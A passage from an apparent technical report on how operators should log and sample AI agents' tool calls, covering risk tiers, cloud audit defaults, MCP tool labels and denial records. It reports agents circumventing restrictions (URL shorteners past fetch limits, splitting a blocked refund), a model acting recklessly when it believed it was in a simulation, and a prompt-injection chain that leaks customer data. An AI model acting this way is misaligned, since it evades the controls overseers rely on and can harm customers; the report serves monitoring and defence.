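Suppose an agent tries the same action ten times in one run and is denied each time. If the operator samples individual calls at 1%, the chance of recording at least one denial is 9.6%. If the operator samples whole runs at 1%, the system keeps all ten denials or none, and the chance is 1%. The average number of recorded denials is the same either way.

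The effect is larger in long runs. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in the PyPI run and reached the real internet at about action 30. A 1% sample of individual actions would almost certainly have included some taken after that point, about 18 on average, and one public web address might have been enough for a first-stage filter to flag the run. But investigators could not have used 18 scattered actions to work out how the model went from a fictional company to a real attack. Sampling individual actions therefore makes long misbehaviour easier to notice but harder to understand than sampling whole runs does. The 6.8% figure for Anthropic's records assumes sampling by run.

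Events can also cluster across runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested its hacking abilities. Sampling each run independently at 10% gives a 61% chance of keeping at least one of the nine. Keeping or dropping all 43 runs together at the same rate reduces that chance to 10%. An operator who samples by customer, by day or by agent version also risks losing a whole cluster of events at once.

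Clustering makes estimated rates less precise, too. A 1% sample of the fleet's runs has 500 runs and 10,000 calls, but the calls in a run share a task and often a mistake. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of calls per run and ρ is the correlation between calls in the same run. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect. With 20 calls per run, the 5% error rate from earlier has these standard errors:

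| Correlation within a run (ρ) | Design effect | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0.22 points |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.37 points |
| 1 | 20 | 0.97 points |

In the last row, the operator effectively has 500 records instead of 10,000, and the rule of three applies to runs. If the sample contains no bad calls, there could still be up to about 300 affected runs a day, which could contain 6,000 bad calls.

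An average also doesn't show whether problems are concentrated in particular tasks. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model treated reckless or dishonest behaviour as acceptable because it thought it was in a simulation. These episodes were concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved operating a graphical interface, and some of those tasks were faulty and had no available solution. Similarly, tianpan.co predicts that agents' failures will cluster around new tools and particular groups of users. It gives no data, but the claim is plausible, and an operator can check it by breaking down the sample by tool and date.

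### How long a monitor takes to reach a verdict

An operator who changes an agent needs to know whether the new version harms anyone. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) shows that records from before the launch may not be enough to determine this, however complete they are. In one of its examples, a hospital tests a policy that gives on-call clinicians a temporary token for exporting data. In one scenario, every token expires before the next shift. In the other, a separate process renews some of them, and the records of a rare group of patients later leak. The test records are identical in both scenarios, so any decision rule that uses only those records must behave the same way in both. If the rule abstains with probability r, it must be wrong at least (1 − r)/2 of the time in one of them. A rule that abstains 20% of the time therefore has an error rate of at least 40% in one scenario.

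The remedy is to collect outcomes after the launch. Behera and Payal's monitor receives a harm or no-harm result for each case, labelled by group, and calculates a range of plausible harm rates for each group. It approves the change if every range is below the 15% limit and rejects it if any range is entirely above that limit. Otherwise it makes no decision.

The monitor ran on simulated data in 18 settings. The true harm rate was 2.5, 5 or 10 points from the limit, the rare group made up 2%, 10% or 50% of cases, and the monitor received either all the outcomes or half of them. It reached a reliable conclusion within 20,000 cases in only four settings. Small margins, rare groups and missing outcomes delayed the conclusion. A method with tighter ranges succeeded in nine settings. A standard statistical interval succeeded in 12, but it is valid only if the operator fixes the time of the check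 in advance, so the operator can't keep watching a dashboard and stop when the answer looks clear.

Sampling can delay the monitor's decision on a change, just as missing outcomes do. Suppose 2% of the fleet's runs, or 1,000 a day, serve one group of customers, and the agent harms 5% of them. By Behera and Payal's formula, with two groups, the monitor typically needs about 900 outcomes from this group before it can approve the change. If the operator has to read a run's full record to judge its outcome, a lower sampling rate means a longer wait.

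| True harm rate (limit 15%) | Outcomes needed | Full capture | 10% sample | 1% sample |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | about 900 | 1 day | 9 days | 90 days |
| 12.5% | about 19,000 | 19 days | 6 months | over 5 years |

The tighter method would shorten these times, but collecting the same number of outcomes would still take ten times as long with a 1% sample as with a 10% sample. Many operators will have replaced the agent before a 1% sample includes enough outcomes.

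In a separate test, the monitor approved none of 272 harmful changes, but Behera and Payal warn that this does not mean zero risk. For a random sample of 272 real changes, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at 1.1%. These cases were constructed, so even that limit doesn't carry over to real deployments.

The monitor's verdict also depends on missing outcomes being unrelated to harm. Uniform sampling meets this condition because it drops records at random, so it delays the verdict but doesn't bias it. Other gaps can bias it. If runs that crash also lose their logs, the remaining runs make the fleet look safer than it is, and the monitor can't detect this. If staff record outcomes only when customers complain, the agent may look more dangerous than it is. Collecting more records in the same way would not correct either bias.

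## Sorting actions into tiers

A tiered policy can log every refund and just a few lookups of the returns page, but only if the logger can distinguish the two. The operator therefore has to sort the agents' calls into tiers before choosing sampling rates.

### Listing and scoring the operations

The operator first lists every tool the agents can reach and every operation each tool offers. A ticket system may let an agent read a ticket, add a note or delete the ticket, and these operations belong in different tiers. The agents' configuration and access credentials show what they could do, including operations missing from old logs because no agent has used them yet.

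*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard format for such a list, modelled on the bills of materials that software makers publish for their components. It covers an agent's tools, permissions, data sources, approval rules and logs. Comparing two versions of the list shows when an agent has gained new powers. In a test, the paper's software caught all 33 planted changes, such as a new tool or disabled logging, but it can only catch changes that somebody has declared.

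They also filled in the list for 13 open-source agents and scored each out of 100 on how well investigators could reconstruct an incident. Coding agents averaged 34.6, and agents that answer questions from a store of documents averaged 21.0. The score combines logging with factors such as tamper resistance and control over changes to prompts, so it doesn't measure the share of actions logged. Companies can add their own logging to these projects. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that an agent comes with adequate records.

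The next step is to score each operation from 0 to 2 on five criteria.

| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | changes nothing | staff can easily undo it | hard or impossible to undo |
| Reach | stays inside the company | goes to an approved supplier | goes to customers, strangers or the public |
| Data | public | internal | personal data or secrets |
| Privilege | rights that every agent has | rights for one agent's job | administrator rights or control of production systems |
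| Value | nothing at stake | some staff time | money moves, or a comparable loss is possible |

Reversibility is easy to overestimate. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, give the example of an agent that sends a supplier an offer and then withdraws it. The supplier may already have acted on the offer, and withdrawing it doesn't undo that. An action that outsiders can respond to should normally score 2 even if the tool has a cancel button.

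An action's highest score should decide its tier, not its total. Giving a colleague administrator rights scores 2 for privilege and 1 for reversibility. Adding a note to a ticket scores 1 each for reversibility, data and privilege. Both total 3, but only the first could let somebody take over the shop. Cut-offs based on totals are also unstable. When Dutta and Moharir scored their 13 agents with two formulas, the rankings were similar (a correlation of 0.73), but only 46% of the agents got the same risk label from both.

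### Four tiers

The operator can turn the scores into tiers with five rules, stopping at the first one that fits:

1. If the system refused the call, or nobody has classified the operation, it goes to full capture.
2. If it scores 2 for reversibility, reach, privilege or value, it goes to full capture.
3. If it reads data that scores 2, it is a sensitive read.
4. If it changes anything, it is a reversible write.
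5. Otherwise, it is a routine read.

Here are the rules applied to eleven calls:

| Call | Reversibility | Reach | Data | Privilege | Value | Tier |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|---|
| Look up the returns page | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | routine read |
| Check how many coffee machines are in stock | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | routine read |
| Open an order with a name and address | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | sensitive read |
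| Fetch the payment system's access key | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | sensitive read |
| Add a note to a support ticket | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | reversible write |
| Pay out a $240 refund | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | full capture |
| Email a customer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | full capture |
| Give a colleague administrator rights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | full capture |
| Put new code on the live website | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | full capture |
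| Request a $480 refund, which a rule blocks | – | – | – | – | – | full capture |
| Run `python cleanup.py` | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | full capture |

Each tier then gets a logging depth and a sampling rate. For the illustrative fleet, a reasonable starting point would be:

| Tier | What the logger keeps | Share recorded in full | Calls per day | Full records per day |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full capture | a full record of every call | 100% | 13,000 | 13,000 |
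| Sensitive reads | metadata for every call, plus the ID of the item opened | 0% | 50,000 | 0 |
| Reversible writes | a full record of a sample, metadata for the rest | 20% | 187,000 | 37,400 |
| Routine reads | a full record of a sample, metadata for the rest | 5% | 750,000 | 37,500 |

The 20% and 5% are judgements, and an operator can change them. The scheme produces about 2.2 GB a day, compared with 20 GB for full capture. A uniform 10% sample with metadata for the remaining calls would take slightly more space, 2.45 GB, but would fully record only about 800 of the 8,000 high-impact actions. The tiered scheme records all 8,000 in full, provided the logger recognises them as high-impact.

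The full record of a refund includes the customer's order, so the top tier will still contain personal data, and the operator has to restrict who can open its records.

A company may already have sorted its agents' actions to decide which ones need approval. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three groups, based on impact and reversibility: actions the agent takes alone, actions it takes while notifying someone, and actions that need a person's approval. The gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the grouping. The company can use the same groups for logging once it also accounts for how sensitive the data is. For example, opening a customer's order changes nothing and might need no approval, but a record of it matters a great deal in a privacy investigation.

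### What cloud systems record by default

Cloud providers faced a similar problem before agents existed, and their audit logs already sort calls into classes.

| System | On by default | Off by default |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | changes to configuration, changes made by Google's own systems, and denials | reads of configuration; reads and writes of users' data, except in the BigQuery database |
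| AWS CloudTrail | management events: reads and writes of configuration | data events: reads, writes and deletions of stored data, among others |
| Kubernetes | nothing | everything, until an administrator supplies a policy |

Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* sorts logs into four classes, which are Admin Activity, System Event, Policy Denied and Data Access. Customers can't switch off the first three, but they can choose not to store Policy Denied logs. Data Access logs are off by default because they "can be quite large". They are also off by default for the servers through which AI agents use Google Cloud's services. The class depends on the permission that a call requires, and Data Access covers permissions both to read data and to change it.

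Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* recommends switching Data Access logs on when possible, though it suggests leaving them out for development projects, where they are less useful. Google therefore seems to leave reads out of its default logging more because of their volume than because most customers don't need a record of them.

AWS logs reads of configuration by default, along with changes to security settings and networks, according to *Logging management events*, but customers can choose to log only writes. For AWS's encryption key service, this removes most of the volume, because routine operations such as encrypting and decrypting count as reads and typically make up more than 99% of events. Writes such as disabling or deleting a key typically account for less than 0.5%. A write-only log works well for finding out who deleted a key but badly for investigating stolen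 data, because a thief may only have needed to decrypt it.

Reads and writes of stored data belong to a separate class. AWS's *Logging data events* lists fetching, storing and deleting files, sending messages to a topic's subscribers, and tool use by AWS's own agents. AWS doesn't log these events by default and charges extra for logging them.

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, makes no general assumption about reads. Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes four levels of detail that an administrator can assign to any kind of request:

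- `None` keeps no record.
- `Metadata` keeps the user, the time, the resource and the type of request.
- `Request` adds the content of the request.
- `RequestResponse` also adds the content of the reply.

The difference between the last two levels matters mainly for reads. A write request usually shows what changed, but the data from a read is in the reply, so `Request` records what somebody asked for but not what they received. The sample policy keeps only metadata for passwords and other secrets so that the log doesn't expose them.

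Kubernetes compares each request with the administrator's rules in order and applies the first match. An agent's logging policy can work the same way, but a broad rule placed too early will prevent the specific rules below it from applying. The last rule in the sample policy assigns `Metadata` to everything the earlier rules missed, which is sensible when the administrator knows all the kinds of request in advance. But agents can gain new tools at any time, so the last rule in their policy should require a full record.

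None of these defaults is adequate for agents. If the shop kept its refund records as files in Google's or Amazon's cloud storage, neither provider would log an agent's changes to them by default. The classes of events that the providers always log are meant to protect the cloud account, but many of an agent's most consequential actions are ordinary writes to business data.

### How rare irreversible actions are

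Keeping a record of every high-impact action is practical only if such actions are rare. The best evidence on how rare they are comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which is also the source of the 0.8% figure used for the fleet. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents made through its public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude examined each call in context and scored its risk and the agent's independence from 1 to 10. Claude also judged whether the action was reversible and what safeguards the agent had.

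Only about 8,000 of the actions (0.8%), such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Anthropic regards this figure as an upper bound on the share with direct human oversight, because Claude often identified human involvement where there was none.

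With a sample this large, the sampling error in the 0.8% is only about 0.02 percentage points. Claude's classification mistakes could cause a much larger error. If it wrongly marked 0.4% of the reversible calls as irreversible, half of the 0.8% would be false alarms. Anthropic checked the method on internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented it from inspecting customers' calls by hand.

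The study has other limits:

- It covers one provider's models, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering.
- Anthropic judged each call separately and couldn't follow whole runs.
- Long tasks with many calls count for more than short ones.
- Some calls came from tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether a financial trade, for example, was real.

The 0.8% figure probably understates the share of a support agent's actions that are high-impact. High-impact actions also include reversible ones that reach customers or change access rights, and a support agent sends far more emails than a coding agent. Even if the true share were 8%, with the additional actions taken from the reversible writes, the fleet's log would grow only from 2.2 GB to about 3.3 GB a day.

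The share of routine reads is just as uncertain. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools, which found that tools that change something outside the model rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026. An operator should count its own calls instead of assuming that three quarters of them are harmless reads.

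Anthropic's risk scores are also evidence against treating all reads as minor. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, compared with 3.6 for deploying fixes to live websites and 2.2 for automated cryptocurrency trading. The scores are only rough comparisons, but they support a separate tier for sensitive reads.

### Shells, browsers and other general tools

The tool `issue_refund` does one thing, so its name is enough to place it in a tier. A general tool can't be placed by name alone, because what it does depends on its arguments. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *Tools* (2026), part of its specification, includes an example tool called `execute_sql` that runs any database query, whether it reads one product's price or deletes the whole price list. If the operator files this tool under routine reads, 95% of deletions will have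 no full record. If the operator files it under full capture, the log will have to keep every price lookup.

The logger therefore has to check the argument. For a shell, the operator can list the commands known to be harmless and fully capture everything else. Listing the dangerous commands instead is riskier, because any command missing from the list would count as routine. Even a list of harmless commands needs care, because some commands are harmless only with certain arguments. The `find` command lists files, but deletes them when run with `-delete`, and `cat` can display a help page or a file full of passwords. One line can also chain several commands, so the logger must check all of them.

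Some tool calls have arguments that reveal almost nothing about what the call will do. `python cleanup.py` could do anything in the script, and a browser agent may ask only to click a point on the screen. The logger then has to classify the call by its effect, such as the files it changed, the number of database rows it altered or the form it submitted to a website. An outside logger attached to the operating system, as described earlier, can observe some of these effects. Effects appear only during or after the call, so the system must keep the content until then. If it can't determine the effect, it should keep the full record.

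Restricting the tool is often simpler. If the agent connects to the database with a read-only login, the database will reject any deletion, and the logger can treat every successful query as a read. The operator still has to separate sensitive reads from routine ones. Some tools have a built-in read-only mode. About 17% of users enable the one in GitHub's tools for agents, according to a blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026).

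### Labels that tools declare

MCP lets a supplier label its tools, which could spare the operator much of this work. Four labels, called hints, indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. By default, the agent's software should assume that a tool without labels can make destructive changes and interact with the outside world.

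The specification requires that software treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted supplier. A supplier can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, according to Model Context Protocol. Labels can also be wrong by accident. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examined tools whose descriptions don't match their code and notes that documentation drift can cause the mismatch. Even an accurate label applies to the whole tool, so one for `execute_sql` must cover both the price lookup and the deletion.

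*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools and found that 58.8% had no labels. Of the 194 suppliers' servers that offered any tools, 72 had labels on every tool and 122 had labels on none, so a missing label reflects the supplier's habits more than the tool itself.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines destructive tools, which can irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. From a sample of 1,000 code repositories in the official MCP registry, it estimates that 70% of these tools have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step (95% interval 43% to 88%). A false label is worse for a logging policy than a missing one. About 5% of the destructive tools that the study's software flagged were labelled read-only or non-destructive, and the share rose to at least 10.6% after including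 destructive tools that the software had missed.

If any supplier labels a tool destructive, the operator can move its calls up to full capture, since a false label would only use some extra storage. The operator should move calls down based on a read-only label only if they trust the supplier or have checked the tool. MCP allows a supplier to change its list of tools at any time, so the operator should recheck a tool whenever its definition changes and treat it as unclassified until it has been rechecked. Tool names are unique only within one supplier's server, so a rule for a tool called `search` must also specify the server.

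### Coverage when the logger misclassifies calls

No classification will be perfect. Suppose the logger recognises a share r of the high-impact actions and records them all in full. It mistakes the remaining 1 − r for routine calls and records those at the routine sampling rate, s. The expected coverage of high-impact actions is then

r + (1 − r)s.

If the logger recognises 90% of high-impact actions and samples routine calls at 5%, coverage is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 90.5%. In the fleet, it would recognise 7,200 of the day's 8,000 high-impact actions and miss 800. About 40 of the missed actions would be in the routine sample, and the other 760 would have no full record.

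| Share recognised (r) | Coverage at s = 5% | Coverage at s = 10% | Coverage at s = 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 17% | 21% | 25% | 59% |
| 50% | 53% | 55% | 75% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 91% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

Doubling the sampling rate from 5% to 10% adds only half a point of coverage when r is 90%. To reach 95% coverage through sampling alone, the operator would have to record half of all routine calls, or 375,000 a day instead of 37,500. Raising recognition from 90% to just under 95% would achieve the same coverage with sampling still at 5%. Each extra point of recognition adds 1 − s points of coverage and each extra point of sampling adds 1 − r, so a point of recognition adds more whenever r is larger than s.

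The formula gives an average, which can hide a serious gap. A logger usually misses actions because someone has put a whole tool in the wrong tier. If the shop adds a second payment service and files it under routine reads, coverage of the refunds made through it is 5%, even if overall coverage stays above 90%. Filing it under sensitive reads would be worse, because that tier has no full records.

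A simple set of rules can recognise far fewer than 90%. Yao and colleagues' software looked for telling verbs, labels, requests for confirmation and descriptions. When they listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found that it had missed 83% of the destructive ones. A logger that used such rules to choose what to keep would have r = 0.17 and coverage of 21%. These figures somewhat understate how well the rules could work in a logger, because the software had to find the tools in source code and overlooked some altogether, whereas an agent's runtime receives a list of them. They also count each tool once, although agents use some much more than others.

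If the operator instead keeps a full record of every call unless a label declares the tool safe, the logger would miss only the destructive tools falsely labeled safe, which are at least 10.6% of the total. Recognition would then be at most 89.4% and coverage at most about 90%. The main argument for sending unknown calls to full capture is that, with the same poor labels, changing the default raises coverage from about 21% to as much as 90%.

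The reversed rule also captures many harmless calls. Yao and colleagues considered a similar rule for approvals, in which the agent's software asks the user before running any tool without a safe label. For tools that their software had flagged but that turned out to be harmless, users would have to answer a prompt in 82% of cases, up from 20%. That many prompts would annoy users and might teach them to click "yes" without reading. Extra records are much less of a burden. If the rule sent 100,000 of the fleet's routine reads to full capture each day, storing the extra data would cost about $1.30 for the first month at Amazon's standard rate. The larger risk is that an unknown tool returns personal data, so the operator should restrict access to these records and classify new tools promptly.

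Careful review can do better than either rule. In the same study, two AI models read the tools' source code and agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases, and a third model decided the rest. Human reviewers agreed with the result for 51 of the 56 tools they felt sure about. In all five disagreements, the models had labeled a harmless or reversible action destructive. In a logging policy, that error would use extra storage but lose no evidence.

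### Harmless steps that add up

Even a logger that classifies every call correctly can miss a consequential sequence of calls. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent has 1,500 euros to spend on a trip. It books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Each booking is within the budget, but together they exceed it. The agent then cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight.

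The same could happen in the coffee machine case. Suppose the shop treats refunds under $50 as reversible writes because it considers them too small for full capture. After the rule blocks its request for $480, the agent pays out ten refunds of $48. At a 20% sampling rate, the log would contain full records of about two of them, and each would look like a minor payment. A threshold based on value should therefore apply to the total for a run or a customer, as well as to each call. Reads should also be counted in total, because an agent that opens 10,000 customer orders in a night is doing a bulk export, even though opening one order is part of its job.

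Reads can also combine into a data leak. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Model Context Protocol describes a demonstration in which the attacker hid instructions in a calendar event and the agent had a tool for running code. A support agent could leak data through three apparently harmless reads. It opens a web page containing hidden instructions, opens a customer's order, and then fetches a second web page whose address includes the customer's details, which gives them to the owner of that site. If the operator classed both web requests as routine and sampled each call independently at 5%, the chance of full records for both would be 0.25%.

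Scoring web requests for reach would help, since a request to an unapproved site sends data to an outside party even when the agent is only reading. For other combinations, the logger has to track what the agent has already done in the run. Once an agent has read both private data and untrusted content, the logger can record in full every later call that could send information out. It should also keep the earlier calls, which show where the instructions came from, if the system hasn't already discarded their content.

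## Recording every denial

The tier rules require full capture of every refused call. The illustrative fleet produces 5,000 of these records a day, or 100 MB. Storage for the first month costs about 7 cents at Amazon's standard rate.

Denials are worth logging because there may be no other evidence of the attempt. A completed refund also appears in the payment system, on the customer's bank statement and in the shop's accounts, so an investigator can reconstruct most of what happened without the agent's log. A refund that a rule blocks before it reaches the payment system leaves no record there, and if the agent's log omits it too, the shop may never learn that the agent tried.

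### Where denials come from

Five kinds of control can refuse an agent's call, and they differ in what they can report about it.

| Source | Example | What it can report | What it often can't report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine (software that checks requests against written rules) | a rule blocks refunds above $300 | the rule, its version and the facts it used | what the user wanted |
| Person | a manager rejects a $480 refund | who decided, and when | the reason, unless the manager types one |
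| Classifier | a model flags a command as an escape attempt | a category, a score and the classifier's version | an exact rule |
| Sandbox or network rule | the operating system stops a script from opening a file | the program, the file and the missing permission | the agent's run |
| Receiving system | the payment system rejects the agent's credentials | an error code | the rule behind it, especially at another company |

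The receiving system has a record of a denial only if it refused the request itself and logs refusals, as Google Cloud does by default. Even then, the agent's log may not show a denial, because some systems return "not found" when a caller requests something it isn't allowed to see, and a logger will record that as an ordinary error.

Each control can log only the calls that reach it. SELinux, a security system for Linux, checks programs against a central policy, but only after Linux checks the ordinary file permissions. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* gives the example of a web page that only the administrator's account may read. The ordinary permissions stop the web server from opening it, so SELinux never checks the request and logs nothing. An operator who collects denials from only one control will miss those from the controls before it.

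Operating system records are also hard to connect to an agent. The example entry in Red Hat's *SELinux denials in the Audit log* gives the program's name, its process ID, the permission refused, and the security labels of the program and of what it tried to access. If an agent's script caused the denial, the program might appear only as `python`. The agent's runtime should log the process ID of every command it starts, so an investigator can match the denial to the command.

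### A denial record in full

Here is a complete record of the blocked refund from the coffee machine run.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Denial ID | D-7731 |
| Time | 14:02:11 |
| Run and call | run 48213, second tool call |
| Agent | support agent, version 3.4 |
| Authority | the shop's support account, acting on a request from the customer who placed order 90417 |
| Attempted call | `issue_refund` |
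| Arguments | order 90417, $480, "item arrived broken", card reference (erased) |
| Refused by | policy engine |
| Rule and version | `refund-limit`, revision 12 |
| Reason | amount above $300, no approval attached |
| Enforced | yes |
| Message to the agent | "Refunds above $300 need approval" |
| Exact repeats | 0 |
| What the agent did next | requested $240, which the rule allowed, then emailed the customer |

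The version of the rule matters because rules change. If the shop raises the limit to $500 next month, a reader who sees only the rule's name may mistake the refusal for a fault. The authority field shows whose rights the agent was using, which helps an investigator tell whether the agent overstepped or its account had the wrong rights. The message to the agent can explain what the agent does next. This one reveals the limit, which would account for a later request for exactly $300.

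The "enforced" field is necessary because a record can be marked "denied" even when nothing stopped the action. Administrators can run SELinux in permissive mode, which logs what the policy would have refused but lets it happen. In Red Hat's example, the web server reads a file in this mode, and the log entry contains both "denied" and `success=yes`. An operator who tests a new refund rule the same way will get denial records for refunds that customers received.

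The logger can't fill in the last field when the denial happens, and it shouldn't edit the record later if the log is append-only. Instead, it can put the denial's ID on the records of the calls that follow, so that software for viewing the log can assemble the whole table.

### What current software exports

Claude Code produces a `tool_decision` event whenever it accepts or rejects a tool call, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*. The event shows whether a person answered "no" (`user_reject`) or closed the prompt without answering (`user_abort`), which is useful because someone who closed the prompt may not have considered the request. Decisions by the operator's own scripts, called hooks, appear as `hook`, and automatic decisions by rules and settings appear as `config`.

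For an investigator, the event has several gaps:

- `config` covers project settings, personal rules, company policy and other sources, and the event doesn't show which one applied.
- `config` also covers failures of the approval prompt itself, such as a connection that closes before anyone answers. A technical fault can therefore look like a refusal by policy. Versions before 2.1.216 blamed these failures on the user.
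- Shell commands appear only if the operator turns on a setting for tool details. Without it, every tool from an MCP server that the user added has the same name, `mcp_tool`.
- Even with the setting on, the event lists only the server and tool name for an MCP tool. The field for the full arguments belongs to the `tool_result` event, which Claude Code doesn't produce for rejected calls.

If the shop connected `issue_refund` to Claude Code through MCP, these events would show that a refund was rejected but not that it was for $480. The operator could save the arguments with a hook and match them to the event, since hooks receive the same call identifier. The operator also has to search for the right event, because a report that counts failed tool results will not include rejections.

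Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026) describes a similar event in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which records a decision and its source. The post suggests 10% sampling for routine monitoring. An operator who adopts that rate should exempt the decision events from sampling.

A policy engine can report more about the rule. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is open-source software that other programs query to decide whether to allow a request. If an operator turns on decision logging, OPA produces an event for each query with the request, the answer, the time and the policy revision, according to OPA's *Decision Logs*. The table compares this event with Claude Code's.

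| Field | Claude Code | OPA |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted action | tool name, with some details if switched on | whatever the calling program sent |
| Rule | not identified | IDs of the rules that succeeded, if their authors added IDs |
| Policy version | not listed | revision number |
| Identity | user's account and email address, when available | address of the calling program, plus any identity in the request |
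| Link to later steps | ID shared by all events from one user prompt | trace ID |

When OPA refuses a request because no rule allowed it, its list of rules may be empty. The policy's author can avoid this by writing the policy to return a reason with the answer. The calling program has to act on that answer, so OPA's log proves that the answer was "no", but not that the program blocked the refund.

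Some decisions depend on facts that change, such as a balance that the policy looks up on another server. OPA can store the results of these lookups so that an engineer can replay the decision later. But if a log event is too large to upload, OPA drops these results first, and the replay may then give a different answer.

Operators can also write rules that drop events from OPA's log. One example in the documentation drops allowed requests, which leaves only the denials. Another keeps only requests to delete or alter something. The second example is risky to copy because it doesn't check whether a request was allowed, so it also drops denied reads. Changing the rule to drop only allowed requests would keep every denial.

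### What the agent does after a denial

In the coffee machine run, the agent responded to the refusal by asking for the correct amount. If it had instead paid out $240 twice, it would have got around the limit and refunded a machine that worked, yet the denial record would have differed only in its last field.

Models sometimes get around restrictions. Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions sorts the cases into four categories, two of which are workarounds by definition. In one, Claude reached data behind an access token or a fee. In the other, it used URL shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Claude also ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw. Anthropic says the real-world impact of all these cases was minimal.

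The report shows that such behaviour occurs, but not how often. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Most of the cases were found in the transcript review that Anthropic began in July. A log of denials alone might have shown those reviewers where a restriction stopped Claude, but not how Claude got past it.

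A tiered policy can easily miss how an agent gets around a denial. Suppose a fetch tool refuses a web address and the agent then opens the same page through a shortened link. The logger records the refusal in full. The second request succeeds and looks like a routine read, so it has only a 5% chance of being recorded in full. Anyone reading the log would probably conclude that the agent gave up after the refusal.

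The simplest remedy is to record the rest of the run in full after any denial, except for sensitive reads, which keep their usual metadata and item ID. If a denial is equally likely at any point in a run of 20 calls, nine or ten calls follow it on average. With one denial in each of 5,000 runs, this would add about 41,000 full records a day and increase the fleet's log from 2.2 GB to about 3.0 GB. The increase could be larger because runs with denials are probably longer than average. An operator could save space by recording only the next five calls in full, but would then miss an agent that works on something else for a while before trying again.

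A workaround can also happen outside the original run. An agent may pass the task to a subagent, so the denial's ID should be passed along with the task. Claude Code makes this easier in its workflows, where all agents, including those started by other agents, share one identifier. A person may also respond to repeated refusals by turning off the checks. Claude Code logs a change of permission mode as a separate event with the old mode, the new mode and, in most cases, the trigger. Without that event, the log would show rejections followed by accepted calls, with no explanation for the change.

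The calls before a denial can matter as much, for example if a web page told the agent to request the refund.

### What SELinux records and silences

SELinux is a useful precedent because, according to CentOS, it logs refusals by default but not permissions. Policy writers can make exceptions with an `auditallow` rule, which logs a permission when SELinux grants it, or a `dontaudit` rule, which stops SELinux from logging a particular refusal.

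The standard SELinux policy that CentOS describes has only one `auditallow` rule. It covers loading a new policy, turning enforcement on or off and changing the policy's settings, all of which could weaken SELinux. An agent's log needs to record many more permitted actions, because a permitted refund can do more damage than a refused one. SELinux's default therefore supports keeping every denial, but it would be a poor model for the rest of an agent's logging policy.

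Denials can also be numerous and harmless. Gentoo Wiki's *Where to find SELinux permission denial details* shows an example policy with 5,341 `dontaudit` rules. According to Red Hat, programs often probe for more access than they need, and these rules keep the probes from filling the log. Agents probably do something similar, for instance by looking for a settings file outside their own folder at the start of every run.

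Red Hat acknowledges that leaving refusals out of the log makes faults harder to diagnose. Leaving them out can also hide an attack. One of Red Hat's example rules stops SELinux from logging failed attempts by Samba, a file-sharing program, to use a network port reserved for Squid, a web proxy. If an attacker took over Samba and tried to use that port, SELinux would still block the attempt but wouldn't log it. An administrator can temporarily turn off all the `dontaudit` rules to log new refusals, but this doesn't recover earlier ones.

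Counting known noise from an agent is safer than leaving it out of the log. If the log shows that agents looked for the missing settings file 1,200 times today, an engineer can ignore the number until it changes.

### Misconfigurations, repeats and secrets

One objection to keeping every denial is that most come from misconfiguration rather than misbehaviour. Experience with SELinux suggests this is often true. Red Hat advises administrators to check first for a wrongly labelled file, then for a change in a program's configuration that SELinux's settings don't reflect. For one refused request, its diagnostic tool gave a wrong label a confidence score of 92.2, far above the other explanations.

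But a misconfigured rule also blocks legitimate work, and an engineer needs at least one full record to correct it. The record also helps prevent a careless correction. SELinux's `audit2allow` tool turns logged refusals into rules that allow the same actions in future, and Red Hat warns against using it as the first response. If the shop did the equivalent with its refund log, it would raise the limit to whatever amount the agents had asked for.

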